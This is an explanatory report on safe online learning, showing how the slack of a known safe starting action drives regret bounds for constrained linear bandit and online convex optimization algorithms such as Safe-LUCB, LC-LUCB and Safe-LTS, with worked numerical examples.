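# How the slack of the known safe starting action affects regret in safe online learning

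## What is the learner asked to do, and what is slack?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that make a series of decisions and improve as they see the results. In safe online learning, the algorithm, called the learner, must also keep some cost below a fixed limit in every round, although at the start it does not know how its actions affect that cost. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give the example of a company that decides how often its app should notify customers. More notifications bring more activity, but they also make more people tire of them and opt out. The company wants as much activity as possible while keeping opt-outs under a threshold, and it has to learn how often it can notify customers without crossing that threshold in the process.

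Theorists usually give the learner one action that is certain to stay within the limit, called the known safe action, so that it can start. This action may be poor in every other way. Its slack is the margin by which it stays within the limit. The learner can move away from the safe action and experiment when the slack is large, but when the slack is very small, almost any departure might break the limit. The learner then gathers information slowly and earns less in the meantime than it could have.

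### Two settings

In round t of a linear bandit, the learner picks an action xₜ, which is a vector of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs. In Pacchiano and colleagues' setting, the learner then sees a reward θ·xₜ and a cost μ·xₜ, each with added noise. The vectors θ and μ are fixed and unknown. The learner knows the limit τ and must choose actions with μ·xₜ ≤ τ. "Bandit" here means that the learner sees results only for the action it took, but because the same μ sets the cost of every action, the cost it sees for one action is also evidence about the costs of other actions.

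Online convex optimization drops the assumption that rewards follow a fixed law. In the version that Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024) study in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, an adversary who has seen the learner's earlier actions picks a new convex loss function fₜ in each round. The learner picks xₜ at the same time, suffers the loss fₜ(xₜ), and then sees the whole function, so it knows what loss every other action would have given. The constraint Ax ≤ b stays the same in every round. The learner knows the vector of limits b but not the matrix A, and its feedback about the constraint is as limited as in the bandit problem, since it sees only Axₜ plus noise.

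Regret measures how much worse the learner does in total than if it had played the best safe action from the start. In the bandit, it is the sum over T rounds of θ·x⋆ − θ·xₜ, where x⋆ is the best action that satisfies the constraint. In the adversarial setting, the best action can change from round to round, so regret compares the learner with the single safe action that has the smallest total loss in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The usual target is regret that grows like √T, which is about 100 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

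Per-round safety means that, with high probability, the actions in all rounds satisfy the constraint. The constraint applies to the expected cost μ·xₜ, so a round in which noise alone pushes the observed cost over the limit is not a violation. A weaker requirement, safety in expectation, is that the average cost over the learner's own randomization meets the limit in each round. Other work lets the learner break the limit and tracks the cumulative violation, which is the sum of the amounts by which it goes over. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, count safe rounds as zero in that sum, because otherwise cautious rounds could offset dangerous ones.

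### An example with one number

Most of the difficulty appears even when the action is a single number x between 0 and 1. Suppose action x earns reward x and has expected cost μx, and the learner observes that cost with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The limit on expected cost is s, a small positive number. Only μ is unknown, so the learner knows that a larger x always earns more.

Action 0 costs nothing whatever μ is, so it is safe, and its slack is s. It also earns nothing. What the learner misses by staying there depends on μ:

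- If μ = s, action 1 costs exactly s, the whole interval is safe, and the best safe action earns 1.
- If μ = 2s, the constraint cuts the interval off at x = 1/2.
- If μ = 1, only actions up to s are safe and there is very little to gain.

The reward gap is the expected reward of the best safe action minus that of the known safe action. In these cases it is 1, 1/2 and s. A learner that keeps playing 0 cannot tell the cases apart, because its cost readings there are only noise.

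### What the learner can rule out

Once the learner has tried other actions, it can discard many values of μ. The standard tool is a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published in 2011. The learner fits an estimate μ̂ₜ to its cost readings by least squares, with a small penalty λ on large values, and records its past actions in the matrix Vₜ = λI + Σ xₖxₖᵀ, where the sum runs over the rounds before t. Its confidence set then consists of every vector v with

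(v − μ̂ₜ)ᵀ Vₜ (v − μ̂ₜ) ≤ βₜ².

This is an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in the directions that the learner has explored and wide in those it has neglected. The theorem gives the radius

βₜ = R √(d log((1 + (t−1)L²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ,

where R is the noise level, L the greatest length of an action and S a known bound on the length of μ. With this radius the true μ lies inside the ellipsoid in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The radius grows only like the square root of a logarithm, while Vₜ can grow in proportion to t in a direction that the learner keeps trying, so in such a direction the ellipsoid shrinks.

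Two approximations of the safe set follow, which Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) use side by side in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*. The pessimistic set contains the actions that meet the limit for every μ in the confidence set:

μ̂ₜ·x + βₜ √(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x) ≤ τ.

The optimistic set contains the actions that meet the constraint for at least one μ in the confidence set. Its formula has a minus sign where the pessimistic set's formula has a plus. As long as the confidence set contains the true μ, the pessimistic set lies inside the real safe set, which lies inside the optimistic set. A learner that plays only from the pessimistic set is therefore safe, and the optimistic set includes every action that might still prove safe.

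If s = 0.1 in the one-number example and the readings so far place μ between 0.05 and 0.4, the pessimistic set is the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the optimistic set is the whole interval from 0 to 1. If μ is really 0.1, action 1 is both safe and optimal, but the learner is not yet allowed to play it.

### Slack and noise

The slack is s = τ − c₀, where τ is the cost limit and c₀ is the expected cost of the known safe action. With several constraints, Pacchiano and colleagues take the smallest difference, because the tightest constraint determines how safe the action is. If a safe action's expected costs are 0.5 below one limit and 0.01 below another, its slack is 0.01.

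The effect of the slack depends on its size relative to the noise in the cost readings. Recording the cost in cents instead of dollars turns a slack of 0.1 into a slack of 10, but does not make the problem easier. If the readings had no noise, one play of any safe x above 0 would reveal μ exactly in the example, and a tiny slack would do almost no harm. With noise of standard deviation σ, the average of n readings at one action is off by about σ/√n, so the learner needs about (σ/s)² readings to detect a difference of size s. That is 100 readings when the slack is a tenth of the noise and 10,000 when it is a hundredth. Gangrade and Saligrama find the same rate when their learner does not know its slack in advance. With unit noise, it has to play the safe action a number of times proportional to 1/s², up to logarithmic factors, to estimate the slack within a factor of two.

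The same ratio appears in the regret bound that Hutchinson and colleagues prove for online convex optimization. Their bound divides a confidence radius by the slack. The radius has two parts, one proportional to the noise level and the other to S, the bound on the constraint's coefficients. The example has unit noise, so its s is already in the right units and can stand for the ratio.

### Where the certificate comes from

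Before the first round, someone must have evidence that the known safe action is safe. Often this evidence is the record of a current practice. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a company's present strategy, whose reward and cost the company has already observed. Khezeli and Bitar (2020) suggest in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* that the safe action in a clinical trial would be the best combination of treatments known to date.

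Khezeli and Bitar constrain the reward itself by requiring that a patient's expected response not fall below a threshold b. The learner knows that the baseline treatment achieves at least b₀, and exploration is possible only if b is below b₀. They call the difference b₀ − b an "exploration budget". This slack depends partly on a decision about how much worse than today's treatment a new one may be in expectation. Because b₀ is only a lower bound on what the baseline achieves, the true slack may be larger than the slack the learner can count on.

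A bound on μ can also certify actions as safe, with no record of past use. If the length of μ is at most S, the cost of action x is at most S times the length of x. When the limit τ is positive, every available action no longer than τ/S is therefore safe, and the learner may play it from the first round. These actions lie in a ball around the origin, which has zero cost and slack τ. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, start their learner with random actions from a set of this kind. If the bound is tight enough that the ball covers every available action, the constraint has no effect and the problem is an ordinary bandit.

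The two kinds of certificate are mathematically nearly equivalent. A learner that knows a safe action x₀ and its exact cost can move the origin of its coordinates to x₀, and the limit in the new coordinates is the slack s. Every available action within distance s/S of x₀ is then guaranteed to be safe. In the one-number example, if the learner knows that μ is at most 1, it can start with any x up to s.

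### The slack of which action?

Researchers consider the slack of three different actions important. To distinguish them, Gangrade and Saligrama write Γ(a) for the slack of any action a, which is the smallest amount by which a stays under its limits, or zero if a is unsafe. This report is mainly about Γ(x₀), the slack of the known safe action x₀.

The largest slack is the maximum of Γ(a) over all actions. Slater's condition, an assumption from optimization theory, is that this maximum is positive. The learner need not know which action attains it. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) study learners that choose a policy, a rule for acting through an episode of several steps. They call the slack of the known policy the "initial margin" d and the largest slack of any policy the "Slater margin" ρ. The margin ρ is never smaller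 than d and can be much larger. For instance, if we extend the one-number example to actions between −1 and 1 and let μ be 1/2, action 0 still has slack s, but action −1 has cost −1/2 and slack s + 1/2. Action −1 also has the worst reward, and the learner can't be sure it is safe without some evidence about the sign of μ.

A known safe action with positive slack implies Slater's condition. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021) note in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* that the converse is false, because a strictly safe choice can exist without the learner knowing which one it is.

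The optimal safe action also has a slack, Γ(x⋆), which Amani and colleagues call the "safety gap". When it is positive and the learner knows its value, their algorithm Safe-LUCB has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. When it is zero, the bound weakens to order T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is roughly 460 instead of 100. The average regret per round still goes to zero, but more slowly.

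Zero slack at the optimum is the usual case. The best safe action in a linear problem tends to lie as far out as the constraint permits, and in the one-number example with μ = s it is exactly on the limit. The T^(2/3) rate of Amani and colleagues is also partly due to their learner's limited feedback. The learner never observes the constraint's value and has to infer it from the losses, which depend on the same unknown vector. Pacchiano and colleagues, whose learner observes the cost, prove √T regret without requiring any slack at the optimum. Zero slack at the starting action is far more serious, because it can leave the learner with no other action it can safely try.

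The names do not help a reader to keep these quantities apart.

| Source | Name | Symbol | Whose slack it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | safety gap | τ − c₀ | the known safe action |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | none | b_min | the known safe action, placed at the origin |
| Khezeli and Bitar | exploration budget | b₀ − b | the baseline treatment, as certified |
| Zuo and Stradi | initial margin | d | the known safe policy, as certified |
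| Zuo and Stradi | Slater margin | ρ | the policy with the most slack |
| Liu and colleagues | Slater's constant | δ | some strictly safe choice, perhaps unknown |
| Gangrade and Saligrama | safety margin | Γ(a) | any action a |
| Amani and colleagues | safety gap | Δ | the optimal safe action |

"Safety gap" thus has two meanings, and a bound in terms of one does not directly apply to the other. Work on policies adds further variants. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) uses ρ for the margin of the "most feasible" solution, which is the largest slack. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) uses b_gap for the slack of a strictly safe policy that the learner does not know. The "Slater gap" in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) is a difference in reward divided by a slack,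 so it grows as the slack shrinks.

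## How much can the learner safely try before it knows the constraint?

The simplest way to use a known safe action is to try small variations on it for a fixed number of rounds, and to start optimizing only when these trials have given a good estimate of the constraint. The slack limits how large the variations can be, so it also determines how long this exploration has to last.

### Small steps give weak signals

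Suppose the learner moves the full certified distance s/S from the safe action in the direction of a unit vector u. The expected cost then changes by (s/S) μ·u, which is at most s in either direction, while the noise stays the same size. To estimate μ·u, the learner has to divide the observed change by s/S, which multiplies the noise by S/s. After n rounds, the estimate is off by about σS/(s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

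Getting the error down to ε thus takes about (σS/(sε))² rounds, so a learner with half the slack needs four times as many. The information from each round is proportional to s². When the safe action is at the origin, the same scaling appears in the matrix V that determines the confidence set. Each action x adds xxᵀ to V, and the size of xxᵀ is the square of the length of x. In d dimensions, the learner also has to divide its rounds among d directions.

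In the one-number example with a slack of 0.1 and μ known to be at most 1, the learner needs 40,000 rounds at x = 0.1 to estimate μ to within 0.05. It would need only 400 if it could safely play x = 1.

A small slack also means the learner needs a more accurate estimate of μ. If μ = s, action 1 is optimal, but the learner can't play even x = 1/2 until it has ruled out every μ above 2s, which requires an error of at most s. Since the learner can only take steps of length s, this takes about 1/s⁴ rounds, assuming one standard error is enough. That is 10,000 rounds for a slack of 0.1 and 160,000 for a slack of 0.05.

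When the slack is zero, the ball shrinks to a point. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) proves that a learner with zero slack can guarantee regret of order √T only if, in the worst case, it exceeds the limit by a total of order σ√(T log T).

### Safe-LUCB

Safe-LUCB, an algorithm by Amani and colleagues, starts with such a phase. The learner tries to minimize a linear loss μ·x subject to μ·Bx ≤ c. It knows the matrix B and the limit c, but it learns about μ only from noisy observations of the loss. The safe action is the origin, so the slack is c.

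For the first T′ rounds, the learner draws random actions from the set of available x with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S. If B is the identity matrix, this is the ball of radius c/S. When B is invertible, a convenient way to draw them is x = εB⁻¹z, where z is a random point on the unit sphere and ε is as large as the available actions permit, up to a maximum of c/S. The average of xxᵀ is then (ε²/d)(BᵀB)⁻¹, and its smallest eigenvalue is

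λ₋ = ε²/(d‖B‖²),

where ‖B‖ is the most that B can stretch a vector of length 1. (An intermediate expression in the paper has ε without the square, but the final one is correct.) This eigenvalue is the information that an average round adds about the direction in which the learner learns most slowly. When the slack limits the ball, ε = c/S, and λ₋ is proportional to c².

After the exploration phase, the learner plays only from the pessimistic set, which may not yet include the optimal action. The slack also affects how much reward this loses. Suppose the optimal action's constraint value is exactly c and the learner's uncertainty about that value is w. The learner can't play this action, but it can play the action scaled towards the origin by the factor c/(c + w). It then misses a fraction w/(c + w) of the optimal action's gain over the origin. With an uncertainty of 0.01, the learner loses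 about 9% of this gain if the slack c is 0.1, and half of it if the slack is 0.01.

Amani and colleagues show that, with high probability, the regret is at most

2T′ + 2√2 ‖B‖Lβ(T − T′) / (c√(λ₋T′ + 2λ)),

plus a term of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, that an ordinary linear bandit would also have. Here β is the confidence radius in the last round, L the greatest length of an action and λ the small penalty in the least-squares fit. The term 2T′ is the price of exploring, since no round can lose more than 2. The fraction is the price of caution afterwards, and it falls as T′ grows. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero, with λ ignored and T′ small compared with T, gives the same exploration length as the paper:

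T₀ = (‖B‖LβT / (c√(2λ₋)))^(2/3).

With this choice, the regret due to caution comes to 4T₀, so the two terms add up to 6T₀. The regret bound therefore grows as the slack shrinks, just as the exploration phase does.

At first sight T₀ depends on the slack only as c^(−2/3), but λ₋ contains the slack too. Substituting ε = c/S gives

T₀ = (√d S L‖B‖²βT / (√2 c²))^(2/3),

which grows as T^(2/3) c^(−4/3). Halving the slack multiplies the length of the exploration phase by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. If the slack is so large that the range of available actions limits the ball instead, λ₋ no longer depends on c, and halving the slack lengthens the phase by a factor of only about 1.6.

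Ignoring constants, a learner with 10,000 rounds should explore for about 460 of them if the slack s is 1, about 1,170 if it is 0.5, and all 10,000 if it is 0.1. The exploration phase fits into T rounds only if s is at least of order T^(−1/4). Equivalently, T must be at least of order 1/s⁴, as in the one-number example. With fewer rounds, the learner can't get far from its starting point, and the bound is no better than the trivial one.

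Safe-LUCB can reach √T regret when there is slack Δ at the optimal action and the learner knows its value, but the dependence on the starting slack remains. Up to logarithmic factors, the length of the exploration phase is then proportional to 1/(λ₋Δ²), which becomes 1/(c²Δ²) when the starting slack limits the ball.

### Perturbing a baseline

Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, use the same plan against an adversary who chooses the losses. Their learner observes every constraint directly, with noise. It also knows a "safe baseline action" xˢ that stays strictly within all the limits, and the exact constraint values Axˢ, typically from data on the baseline's past use. It therefore knows the slack s, which the paper calls the safety gap.

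Their algorithm, SO-PGD (safe online projected gradient descent), begins with T₀ rounds of random perturbations:

xₜ = (1 − γ)xˢ + γζₜ, with γ = s/S.

Here S bounds the length of every row of A, and ζₜ is a random vector of length at most 1, with mean zero and variance σ_ζ² in every direction. With high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of V after T₀ rounds is at least γ²σ_ζ²T₀/2, so the information per round is again proportional to s².

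The proof that these perturbations are safe has a gap, because it works only if the baseline's costs are nonnegative. Suppose the constraint is x ≤ 0.1 and the baseline is −0.1, so the slack is 0.2. With S = 1, the formula permits the action 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.12, which is over the limit. Dividing γ by 1 + L repairs the proof and keeps γ proportional to the slack.

When exploration ends, the learner computes a pessimistic set once and keeps it for all remaining rounds. In each of these rounds it takes a step against the gradient of the latest loss and then moves to the nearest point in the set. With T₀ = T^(2/3), Chaudhary and Kalathil bound the regret by

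2LG T^(2/3) + 2LG√T + (LG√(8d) β / (C(A,b) γσ_ζ)) T^(2/3),

where G is the steepest gradient of any loss and C(A,b) is a constant that depends only on A and b. The three terms are the price of exploring, the usual regret of gradient descent, and the price of optimizing over a set that is too small. Only the last contains γ. Since γ = s/S, halving the slack doubles this term if everything else stays the same.

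However, C(A,b) may also change with the slack. This constant describes how far the edge of the safe set moves when the limits tighten. If every limit falls by τ, the nearest point that is still safe is at most √d τ/C(A,b) away. In the one-number example with μ = s, lowering the limit by τ moves the edge from 1 to 1 − τ/s. C(A,b) can then be no larger than s, so the last term grows at least as fast as 1/s². Safe-LUCB has the same two powers of the slack, one from weak signals and one from the geometry of the safe set.

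SO-PGD also explores for T^(2/3) rounds however small the slack is. If the learner balanced the two sources of regret as Safe-LUCB does, it would explore for a number of rounds proportional to (T/(C(A,b)s))^(2/3). In the one-number example, where C(A,b) = s, the regret bound would then grow as s^(−4/3) instead of s^(−2).

The theorem also requires T to be at least (√8 βL/(γσ_ζs))³. Since γ is proportional to s, this minimum grows as 1/s⁶, so halving the slack multiplies it by 64. The proof needs the uncertainty about the costs to be smaller than the slack by the end of exploration. That takes on the order of 1/s⁴ exploration rounds, and T is the 3/2 power of the number of exploration rounds.

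In their main simulations, Chaudhary and Kalathil ran a million rounds, 10,000 of them for exploration, with a noise standard deviation of about 0.03. The actions they plotted were all safe, and regret divided by T^(2/3) settled at about 20 for linear losses and 4 for quadratic ones. But they drew the baseline at random and did not report how regret varies with its slack, so these runs are evidence for the growth with T but not with 1/s.

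### What a fixed exploration phase wastes

Both algorithms draw every exploratory action from the same small region, although the learner may later have enough data to certify a much larger one. In the one-number example with s = 0.1 and μ = s, the learner starts at x = 0.1. Once it has shown that μ is at most 1/2, it can safely play x = 0.2, where each round is four times as informative as at the start. Once it has shown that μ is at most 1/4, it can safely play x = 0.4, where each round is sixteen times as informative.

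A learner that moves outwards at these two points can certify the action 1/2 after about 1,900 rounds instead of 10,000, again counting one standard error as enough. If the slack s is 0.01 and the learner moves outwards each time it halves its bound on μ, it needs about 300,000 rounds instead of 100 million. The number of rounds grows roughly as log(1/s)/s² instead of 1/s⁴.

Amani and colleagues also describe a variant of Safe-LUCB that ends its exploration phase early if the data show that the optimal action has slack. Until the phase ends, the learner still draws its actions from the initial set. In one of their simulations, leaving the phase out entirely led to much higher regret.

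Khezeli and Bitar's learner explores around a safe action that changes over time. It mixes this action with a random one, giving the random one a weight proportional to the slack. In their simulation, where the available actions form a disk of radius 1, a slack of 0.448 allows a weight of 0.224. The safe action is the baseline at first and later the action with the highest guaranteed reward, so exploring loses less reward. The weight never increases, though, and the leading term in their bound on the number of exploratory rounds is inversely proportional to the square of the slack. The learner's regret is still of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, but they constrain the reward itself, so the best action is also the one furthest from the limit.

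*Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) likewise measures the constraints around the learner's current position, which moves towards the optimum as the estimates improve. The measurements are taken at a fixed distance from that position, and the paper proves how fast the learner converges to a good final action, but not how much it loses on the way. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute the T^(2/3) regret of SO-PGD to its separate exploration phase, and they achieve √T regret by learning the constraint while optimizing.

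## Why do safe bandit regret bounds grow as one over the slack?

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that an algorithm called LC-LUCB (linear constraint linear upper confidence bound) can reach √T regret in a linear bandit with a safety constraint in every round, without a separate exploration phase. Their bound has a factor equal to the reward gap divided by the slack, and most later algorithms have a similar factor in their bounds.

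In each round, LC-LUCB estimates θ and μ by least squares and works out the pessimistic set. From that set it plays the action with the largest value of

θ̂ₜ·x + α_r βₜ √(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x).

The first term is the estimated reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which draws the learner towards actions it knows little about. Ordinary linear bandit algorithms use the same rule with α_r = 1. LC-LUCB needs a larger α_r, and how much larger depends on the slack.

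### How much of the way to the optimum is safe

At first the optimal action x⋆ is usually outside the pessimistic set, so the learner can't play it. But the mixture γx⋆ + (1 − γ)x₀ of the optimal action and the known safe action x₀ is inside the set if γ is small enough. The learner can't aim for this mixture because it doesn't know x⋆, so the mixture serves only as a benchmark in the proof.

Let w = βₜ √(x⋆ᵀVₜ⁻¹x⋆) be the confidence width at x⋆, the most by which the estimate of its cost can be off. The true cost of x⋆ is at most τ, so the estimate is at most τ + w. The learner adds a safety margin of α_c w, where α_c is at least 1, so the pessimistic cost of x⋆ is at most τ + (1 + α_c)w.

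The learner knows the cost c₀ of the safe action exactly, so it only has to estimate μ in directions perpendicular to x₀. As a result, the pessimistic cost of the mixture is a weighted average: (1 − γ) times c₀ plus γ times the pessimistic cost of x⋆. The largest γ that keeps this average within τ satisfies

γ ≥ s / (s + (1 + α_c)w).

Safe-LUCB's analysis has a fraction of the same form. The mixture gives up a fraction 1 − γ of the reward gap, which we can call g. This loss is at most

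(1 − γ)g ≤ (1 + α_c) w g / s.

The price of caution is thus roughly the reward gap times the width, divided by the slack.

### A larger bonus

An ordinary bandit learner picks the action with the highest optimistic reward from a set that includes x⋆. This optimistic reward is therefore at least the true reward of x⋆, a property called optimism. If the chosen action is worse than x⋆, the learner must have overestimated its reward, and playing it corrects the error.

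Under a safety constraint, the pessimistic set may not contain x⋆. The learner might then settle on a mediocre but well-explored action. It would stop gathering evidence about the direction of x⋆, and the set would stop growing in that direction.

Pacchiano and colleagues prevent this by making the bonus large enough that even the mixture looks at least as good as x⋆ really is. The optimistic reward of the mixture is at least

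θ·x⋆ − (1 − γ)g + γ(α_r − 1)w.

The middle term is what the mixture loses by stopping short of x⋆. The last term is what remains of the bonus after one multiple of it has covered the possible error in the reward estimate. Optimism holds if the last term is at least as large as the loss. Since the bound on γ implies that (1 − γ)/γ is at most (1 + α_c)w/s, it is enough that

α_r − 1 ≥ (1 + α_c) g / s.

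The width w cancels because the loss and the bonus are both proportional to it, so one fixed value of α_r works in every round, however little the learner has explored the direction of x⋆. This proof doesn't need the initial exploration that Safe-LUCB's proof requires to gather a minimum amount of information about every direction.

LC-LUCB sets α_c = 1. It doesn't know the reward gap g, but it knows the reward r₀ of the safe action and that no reward exceeds 1, so g is at most 1 − r₀. This gives

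α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s.

With r₀ = 0 and a slack of 0.1, the bonus is 21 times as large as in an ordinary bandit.

### Adding up the rounds

Once optimism holds, the regret in a round is at most the amount by which the learner overestimates the action it plays. That amount is proportional to α_r βₜ√(xₜᵀVₜ⁻¹xₜ), so the last step is to sum the square roots over all rounds.

The elliptical potential lemma, a standard result, bounds the sum of the widths √(xₜᵀVₜ⁻¹xₜ). When the learner plays xₜ, the determinant of V grows by a factor of 1 + xₜᵀVₜ⁻¹xₜ. The determinant grows at most polynomially in T, so the terms xₜᵀVₜ⁻¹xₜ sum to at most order d log T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widths sum to at most order √(dT log T). In one dimension, a learner that plays x = 1 in every round has widths of about 1/√t, which add up to about 2√T.

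Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of LC-LUCB is at most

α_r β_T √(2Td log(1 + TL²/λ)).

Since β_T grows like √d, this is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/s) d√T, up to logarithmic factors. (The proof overlooks that the true θ can lie on the opposite side of the estimate from the optimistic one. The factor α_r should be 1 + α_r, which makes little difference when the slack is small.)

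For small s, halving the slack doubles this bound and multiplies Safe-LUCB's bound by about 2.5. Ignoring dimension and logarithmic factors, this bound improves on the trivial one once T is of order 1/s², compared with 1/s⁴ for Safe-LUCB's.

The weak signals near the safe action don't add another power of 1/s, because the learner can't stay near the safe action for long. In the one-number example, the learner plays the mixture, whose width is γw. The bound on γ implies that γw is at least s(1 − γ)/2, so whenever the learner misses more than half the reward gap, the width of its action is at least s/4. The squared widths sum to order log T, ignoring β, so there can be only about 1/s² such rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The learner in the previous section that moved outwards in steps needed about the same number of rounds, and LC-LUCB moves outwards without a schedule.

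### Reward gap per unit of slack

If x⋆ is exactly on the limit, going from x₀ to x⋆ raises the expected cost by s and the expected reward by g, so each unit of added cost brings g/s units of reward. A learner whose cost estimate may be off by w has to stay about w below the limit, which loses it about (g/s)w in reward. In the one-number example, where action x has reward x and cost μx, the ratio g/s is 1/μ whenever the limit restricts the learner.

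A small slack is therefore not always a serious problem. If the safe action has a slack of 0.01 and its reward is only 0.01 below the optimum, the ratio of reward gap to slack is 1. With a slack of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the ratio is 10 and the problem is harder, even though the slack is ten times larger. One sentence in Pacchiano and colleagues' paper describes a smaller ratio as harder, but their theorem implies the opposite.

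A good safe action helps LC-LUCB only if it is known to be good, because α_r depends on 1 − r₀, not the true gap. In the one-number example with μ = 1 and s = 0.1, the true ratio is 1, but the safe action has zero reward, so LC-LUCB still uses a bonus 21 times the ordinary one.

The ratio multiplies √T because the optimum usually lies on the limit. A learner with noisy estimates of the constraint can certify actions ever closer to the limit but never one exactly on it, so it loses some reward to caution in every round. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) instead places a floor on the reward itself, requiring every action to earn at least a fixed fraction of what a baseline action earns. The optimal action exceeds this floor by a margin, so after enough exploration the pessimistic set contains it, and caution no longer reduces the reward.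 The learner falls back on a slightly perturbed baseline in only about log T rounds. The baseline's slack affects how long this initial exploration lasts, but it doesn't multiply the √T term.

### Why the learner needs intermediate actions

The proof assumes the mixtures of x₀ and x⋆ are available. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore require the action set to be star-convex around x₀, which means the line segment from x₀ to any other action lies in the set. Every convex set that contains x₀ meets this condition. Some nonconvex sets do too, such as the doses of several drugs that can't be combined, where each dose can range from zero to some maximum and zero is the safe action. Gangrade and Saligrama give an example of this kind.

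If the one-number example allowed only the actions 0 and 1, the learner could not approach action 1 in small steps, and without prior evidence it could never certify that action 1 was safe. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore use safety in expectation when they study a finite list of unrelated actions.

With several constraints, the same regret bound holds with the smallest slack in place of s.

### The one-number example over a million rounds

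Suppose the problem has one dimension, the safe action has zero reward, T = 10⁶, δ = 0.05, and λ, R, S and L are all 1. Then β_T is about 5.1, the square root in the theorem is about 5,257, and the bound is about 26,800 times α_r.

With a slack of 0.1, α_r is 21 and the bound is about 563,000 (590,000 with the corrected factor of 22). A learner that plays 0 in every round loses at most 1,000,000, so the theorem guarantees a little less than half of the optimal reward. With a slack of 0.05, the bound is about 1,100,000 and guarantees nothing. Without a safety constraint, α_r would be 1 and the bound about 27,000.

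The regret bound drops below the trivial bound after about 270,000 rounds when the slack is 0.1, and after about 44 million when the slack is 0.01.

The learner does better than these numbers suggest. In one dimension, LC-LUCB always plays the largest x it can certify, whatever the size of its bonus. If μ = s and we ignore the random error in its estimate of μ, tracking the width from round to round and adding up the losses gives a regret after a million rounds of roughly 120,000 for a slack of 0.1 and 270,000 for a slack of 0.05. So the learner earns most of the available reward even where the theorem guarantees nothing. Halving the slack more than doubles the regret here because the regret from the early rounds, when the learner is still close to 0, grows roughly as 1/s².

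### Random perturbations in place of a bonus

LC-LUCB is hard to run on many action sets because it has to maximize a convex function, which can be intractable even when the set is convex. The maximization is easy if the action set consists of finitely many line segments that start at x₀. The learner then goes as far along each segment as the pessimistic set allows and compares the end points.

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem with an algorithm called Safe-LTS. In Thompson sampling, the learner adds random noise to its estimate and acts as if the result were true. In each round, Safe-LTS draws a random vector η, adds βₜVₜ^(−1/2)η to its estimate of θ, and plays the action in the pessimistic set that is best for the perturbed estimate. The perturbed reward is linear in the action x, so if the action set is convex,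 the learner only has to solve one convex optimization problem per round.

The safe action is the origin, which has zero cost, so the slack equals the limit. As in LC-LUCB, the proof compares the learner's choice with x⋆ scaled by s/(s + 2w). The perturbed estimate has to be optimistic only with some fixed probability, because optimistic rounds then occur often enough to bound the regret in the others. For this, η must have a component of at least 1 + 2LS/s in any given direction with that probability. The product LS is an upper bound on the reward of any action, so 1 + 2LS/s is LC-LUCB's factor with a cruder bound on the reward gap.

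A random vector with a large enough component in every direction is about √d times longer than any one of those components. Safe-LTS therefore has regret of order d^(3/2)√T instead of d√T. Gangrade and Saligrama note that all known computationally efficient algorithms for linear bandits have this extra factor of √d in their regret, with or without unknown constraints.

Moradipari and colleagues simulated Safe-LTS in four dimensions for 10,000 rounds. Averaged over 20 random problems, its regret was of the same order as that of a Thompson sampling learner that knew the true safe set. A variant whose noise shrinks steadily over the run had even lower regret. They have no proof for this variant, but its result fits the idea that the learner needs the extra noise mainly while the pessimistic set is small.

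They also tried choosing actions from the pessimistic set with a bonus instead of noise. On one problem, regret seemed to grow faster than √T with both the ordinary bonus and a bonus enlarged by the factor 1 + 2LS/s. The result for the ordinary bonus matches the failure described above. The result for the enlarged bonus is weak evidence against large bonuses, because Pacchiano and colleagues later proved √T regret for nearly the same algorithm, and a single problem with 10,000 rounds can't establish how regret grows in the long run.

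### Choosing a direction first

A fixed α_r has to be large enough for the worst case, and it stays that large even after the learner has learned the constraint well. Hutchinson and colleagues avoid this with ROFUL (restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits). The algorithm first picks the action with the highest optimistic reward from the optimistic set, using an ordinary bonus. That action may be unsafe, so ROFUL shortens it, keeping its direction, until it is in the pessimistic set or short enough to be safe under the known bound on μ.

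The safe action is again the origin. The learner has to keep at least a fraction s/(s + 2w) of the chosen action, where w is now the width at that action and not at x⋆. As the learner collects data, w shrinks and the fraction approaches 1. The regret is at most

(2(‖θ‖ + S)/s) β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))),

where S bounds the length of μ and no action is longer than 1.

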